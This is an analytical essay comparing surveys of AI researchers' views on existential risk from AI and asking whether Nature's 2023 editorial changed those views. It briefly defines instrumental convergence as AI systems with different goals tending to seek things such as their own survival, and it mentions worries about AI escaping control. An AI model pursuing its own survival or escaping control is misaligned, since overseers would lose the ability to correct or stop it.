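AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016. It presents the latest round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The group collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) includes the wording and results of the main extinction question from the 2023 round.

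The widely repeated figure of 3% comes from University College London (UCL), where O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers to describe their main worry in their own words. A much smaller survey, by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured agreement with nine statements about AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.)

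| Survey | Answers | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 | Probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" from AI | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 people in the whole survey | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 3,718 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% existential risk |
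| Field, published 2025 | 111 people in the whole survey | "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agree |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 people in the whole survey | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% agree |

Field's two results come closest to measuring legitimacy separately from belief. The percentages add up to 120, so if everyone responded to both statements, at least 20% of the sample thought the danger was exaggerated but still thought their colleagues should be concerned about it.

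The sample is small, and Field recruited some participants through a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety. But safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample and don't explain the result. On a scale from 1 to 5, academics' average agreement that researchers should be concerned was 3.95, compared with 3.92 for the whole sample. The statement also doesn't quite fit the question here, since a person can want engineers to be concerned about catastrophe without wanting a journal to publish papers on extinction.

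AI Impacts found similar support for research in the 2024 survey, where 72% of respondents wanted more or much more work on AI safety, according to Portfolio. But "safety" ranges from unreliable chatbots to human extinction, so respondents could have supported more safety work while thinking the idea of extinction absurd.

In Field's survey, 70% of academics had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. (Field's abstract says that only 21% of the experts had heard of it, but this can't be right, because the detailed results imply that 37% knew at least a little about it.) The least concerned people were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that explaining them would be a good start. The cause could easily run the other way, because people who already worry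 about AI have more reason to read about it. Either way, many AI researchers have not studied the arguments for existential risk, and they are the most likely to rely on a journal's judgement.

### Who didn't answer

All these surveys have low response rates. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 round, and about a tenth of the recipients responded. Field's response rate was also about a tenth. The UCL team reports 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3% of those invited finished it.

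Critics of AI Impacts suspect that people who dislike questions about extinction quit its survey partway through, which would leave worried people overrepresented in the results. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the final page. Even if everyone who quit had been among the least concerned, the median answer would still have been 5%. This addresses the complaint about people who quit, but not the larger problem of the roughly 90% who never began the survey.

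Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, audience members answered almost the same question as the researchers and gave an average probability of 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, so that figure is not a sound estimate of opinion across Harvard. The surveys of researchers are much better because their organizers chose whom to invite, but the people who replied may still be unusually interested in the subject.

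The organizers also have their own views, and each group asked the question more likely to produce an answer that suited it. The UCL team describes AI Impacts as focused on existential risk, and Jan Brauner, a co-author of the 2023 survey, helped write the extinction statement. Jack Stilgoe, one of the UCL authors, has said that talk of existential threats can create a smokescreen for other dangers.

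### Why one question gives 3% and another gives 10%

The 3% is a share of people, while the 10% is the median probability given in the sample.

A hundred researchers could all put the chance of extinction at 10% and all be sure that AI will spread false information. Asked for their single greatest worry, 97 of them might name false information, because it is already happening and they can picture it, and three might name extinction. Both surveys would then be correct, and each researcher's answers would be consistent.

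The same contrast appears within AI Impacts' own sample, which is good evidence that something like this is happening. According to Portfolio, 83% of the researchers thought AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% said so about powerful AI with badly set goals. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 AI experts and 400 American voters to rate likelihood and impact separately. Both groups considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging.

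The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One respondent in the last category feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which would count as an existential catastrophe under AI Impacts' wording. Adding these three categories to the 3.4% for existential risk gives at most 10.4%, which could move existential risk from sixteenth place to second, just behind malicious use at 10.6%. But other categories would also grow if related ones were combined. The UCL team notes that malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use together account for nearly 25% of responses, so worries about what people do with AI would still come well ahead of worries about AI escaping control.

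Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped its categories, and calls the result a corrective to media hype about extinction. The result is a fair description of what researchers have on their minds, but it doesn't show that extinction is an improper subject for research. Only 4.5% of the answers mentioned bias and 1.3% the environment, and that doesn't mean scientists should ignore either.

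However, a sceptic could argue that the 10% estimate is undermined by the fact that only 3% of researchers named extinction as their greatest worry. Someone who firmly believed there was a one in ten chance of everyone dying would surely name it. That so few did suggests that many don't hold the estimate firmly. People who have never thought about extinction will still enter a number when they have to give a percentage, and some may choose 10% only because they can't rule extinction out.

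AI Impacts' other results support this suspicion. Researchers said 2042 when asked when there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked when people could automate every occupation. The questions' definitions differ, but hardly enough to explain 56 years, and AI Impacts itself isn't sure why the gap is so large. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in one of the surveys and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the extinction questions didn't specify a mechanism. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She is right that this is worth asking, but the answers may still be unreliable.

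Some headline figures look comparable but are not. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practice continued. Its examples of a catastrophe are over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and losses on that scale could occur without any deaths.

Asking researchers for the probability of extinction probably exaggerates how much they think about it, while asking for their greatest worry understates how many take it seriously. Neither set of answers supports the idea that only a few eccentrics consider it possible.

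### A doubled median

The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, after *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about AI doomsday. This is weak evidence that the editorial failed, because the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People answer such questions in round numbers, and many chose exactly 5% in 2023, so a small shift in responses can move the median from one popular answer to the next. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure.

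The two rounds may also have surveyed different people, since AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2023 to the later one. Perhaps hardly anyone changed their mind and newcomers to the field were more worried. Even if researchers did become more worried, an editorial could still have influenced them, because the median might have risen further without it.

### When *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden

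The best experiment on how a *Nature* editorial affects its readers tested the journal's October 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden for president, not an editorial on AI. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, ran the preregistered experiment on 4,260 Americans in July and August 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement with a screenshot and a link, and the others read about *Nature*'s new visual design. All then answered questions about the journal, the candidates and scientists in general, and could ask for articles on vaccines from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites.

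The message badly damaged *Nature*'s reputation among Trump supporters. Their trust that the journal was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations, and trust that it was unbiased fell by 0.63. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.8 large. The share of Trump supporters who requested *Nature*'s vaccine articles fell from 37% to about 23%. Their trust in American scientists in general fell by only 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* rose very slightly.

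*Nature*'s endorsement of Biden over Trump hardly changed anyone's opinion of the candidates, but people who disagreed with it thought less of *Nature* afterward.

This result doesn't transfer directly to AI researchers, because the participants were members of the public and the subject was an election. Most Americans had firm opinions about Trump, whereas many AI researchers have never studied the arguments about extinction and may be easier to sway. Researchers also know *Nature* from its papers, so one editorial should change their opinion of it less. Zhang mentions an earlier experiment in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility, and an editorial about AI regulation is more like that kind of policy advocacy than like endorsing a candidate. Participants read the message only once, and Zhang didn't test whether the effect lasted.

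One finding probably also applies to the AI editorials. Trump supporters who hadn't expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were certain it had endorsed someone. People seem to have treated the endorsement as news about the journal. A researcher who worried about extinction and remembered that *Nature* had defended such worries in 2016 could have reacted to the 2023 editorial in the same way, thinking less of *Nature*'s judgement on AI rather than of her own subject. Huw Price and Matthew Connelly reacted like this in public.

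If many researchers felt the same, they might have stopped sending *Nature* their work, the way Trump supporters stopped asking for its vaccine articles. Papers on extinction would then have become rarer in *Nature* even as research on the subject grew elsewhere.

### What a citation shows

Citation counts are a limited measure of an editorial's influence because they combine praise and criticism. In a database, Price's attack on the editorial counts as much as a paper that agrees with it.

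Other authors cite the editorial without taking sides. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use it as their example of the view that nearer risks should come first, and pair it with an article in *Science* for the opposing view. They say their results favour neither. Their reference list credits the unsigned editorial to a "B. Smith", so they probably didn't choose it for its author's standing. Such mistakes can also make citation counts unreliable, since software that matches citations by author may miss some of them.

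Citations are worst at detecting the effect that should most worry critics of *Nature*, which is that the editorial may have discouraged people from studying AI existential risk. If it persuaded a student to work on something else, she never wrote the paper that might have cited it. An editorial that discouraged most research on the subject could therefore have few citations.

For articles that warn of extinction, the journal's influence is hard to separate from the authors' reputations. Bengio and Hinton are so prominent that people would have cited their article on extreme risks wherever it had appeared. Measuring what *Science* added would require comparing the article with an equally good one by the same authors in a less famous journal, and no such article exists.

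### Other reasons for the change

Research on extinction risk has probably become more respectable since 2023. *Science* published the extreme-risks article in 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published AI Impacts' 2023 survey in 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study that put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models, opens by stating that the subject has moved from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate. That statement comes from people who study extinction risk and is not a measurement, but few authors would have risked making it ten years earlier.

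Better AI is the most obvious cause. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers saw an even chance of machines outdoing people at everything by 2061. That date moved only to 2059 in the 2022 survey, then to 2047 a year later, the biggest jump in the series. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys and surprised researchers, which can easily explain why they brought forward their forecasts of what machines will be able to do, while an editorial about doomsday can't.

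Prominent scientists are another likely cause. Much like journals, they influence people by showing that a serious person can hold an opinion, and Geoffrey Hinton has more authority on AI than any editor. His public warnings began only weeks before *Nature*'s editorial appeared, so an annual survey can't separate his effect from the editors'. He was still giving warnings in September 2026, when he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The non-profit Palisade Research has also published interviews with twelve current and former laboratory employees. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them put the chance of extinction at about half.

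Governments can affect funding and careers directly, as Britain and the United States did when they set up their AI safety institutes. A researcher who sees a government advertising jobs in her field doesn't need an editorial in *Nature* to know that the field is respectable. In 2026 the American government went further and temporarily blocked the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*.

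The 2026 break-ins can't explain the answers AI Impacts collected in 2024, but they may have changed opinions since. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers in October 2026, and that nearly 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample was small and the question was different, so the result can't be compared directly with the earlier figures. The poll also followed weeks of resignations and warnings that, as Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) observed, had caught the attention of many non-experts, so it can't separate the effect of the break-ins from the effect of the headlines.

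Researchers may also have influenced editors. *Nature*'s editors had spoken to academics who already thought that talk of extinction was a distraction, and *Science* published Bengio and Hinton after both had become famous for their warnings. If editors mostly publish what respected researchers already think, their journals will closely match scientific opinion without having shaped it.

The editorials therefore probably had little effect on what AI researchers believe about extinction. They may have had more effect on scientists in other fields, who read *Nature* and *Science* regularly and know less about AI, but none of these surveys was designed to sample those scientists.

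### What a causal study would need

An experiment could copy Zhang's. It would randomly assign researchers from several fields to read either *Nature*'s editorial or something irrelevant. They would then estimate the probability of extinction, say whether that risk is a proper research subject, and decide whether to fund a hypothetical grant application about it. Asking all three questions would show whether an editorial can make a subject less respectable without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. Half of those who read the editorial should see it attributed to *Nature* and half to an unknown blog, to separate the effect of the journal's name from that of the argument. A second questionnaire six months later would show whether any effects had lasted.

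The study would need roughly 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, about the size of the gain in trust among Biden supporters. If one in ten invited scientists responded, the researchers would have to invite more than 31,000. Field has already tried something similar on a small scale, randomly assigning 111 participants to read one of four texts about AI. That left about 28 people per text, enough to detect only a large effect.

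Such an experiment would show what an editorial can do to people who read it, but not what *Nature*'s editorial did in 2023. Measuring that would require the journals' submission records, including rejected papers, and a comparison of *Nature* with similar journals that published no such editorial. Even this comparison could mislead if the editorial caused some authors to switch journals. Suppose *Nature* and a rival each received 20 papers a year on extinction risk before the editorial, and would each have received 35 afterwards if nobody had switched. If five authors took offence and each sent one paper to the rival instead, *Nature* would get 30 and the rival 40. The gap of ten would look like a serious loss to the subject, even though the two journals would still have received 70 papers in total.

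The researchers would also have to find out how many scientists saw the editorial. If reading it made people five percentage points less likely to support research on extinction, and one AI researcher in twenty read it, support across the field would fall by a quarter of a percentage point, far too little for any existing survey to detect.
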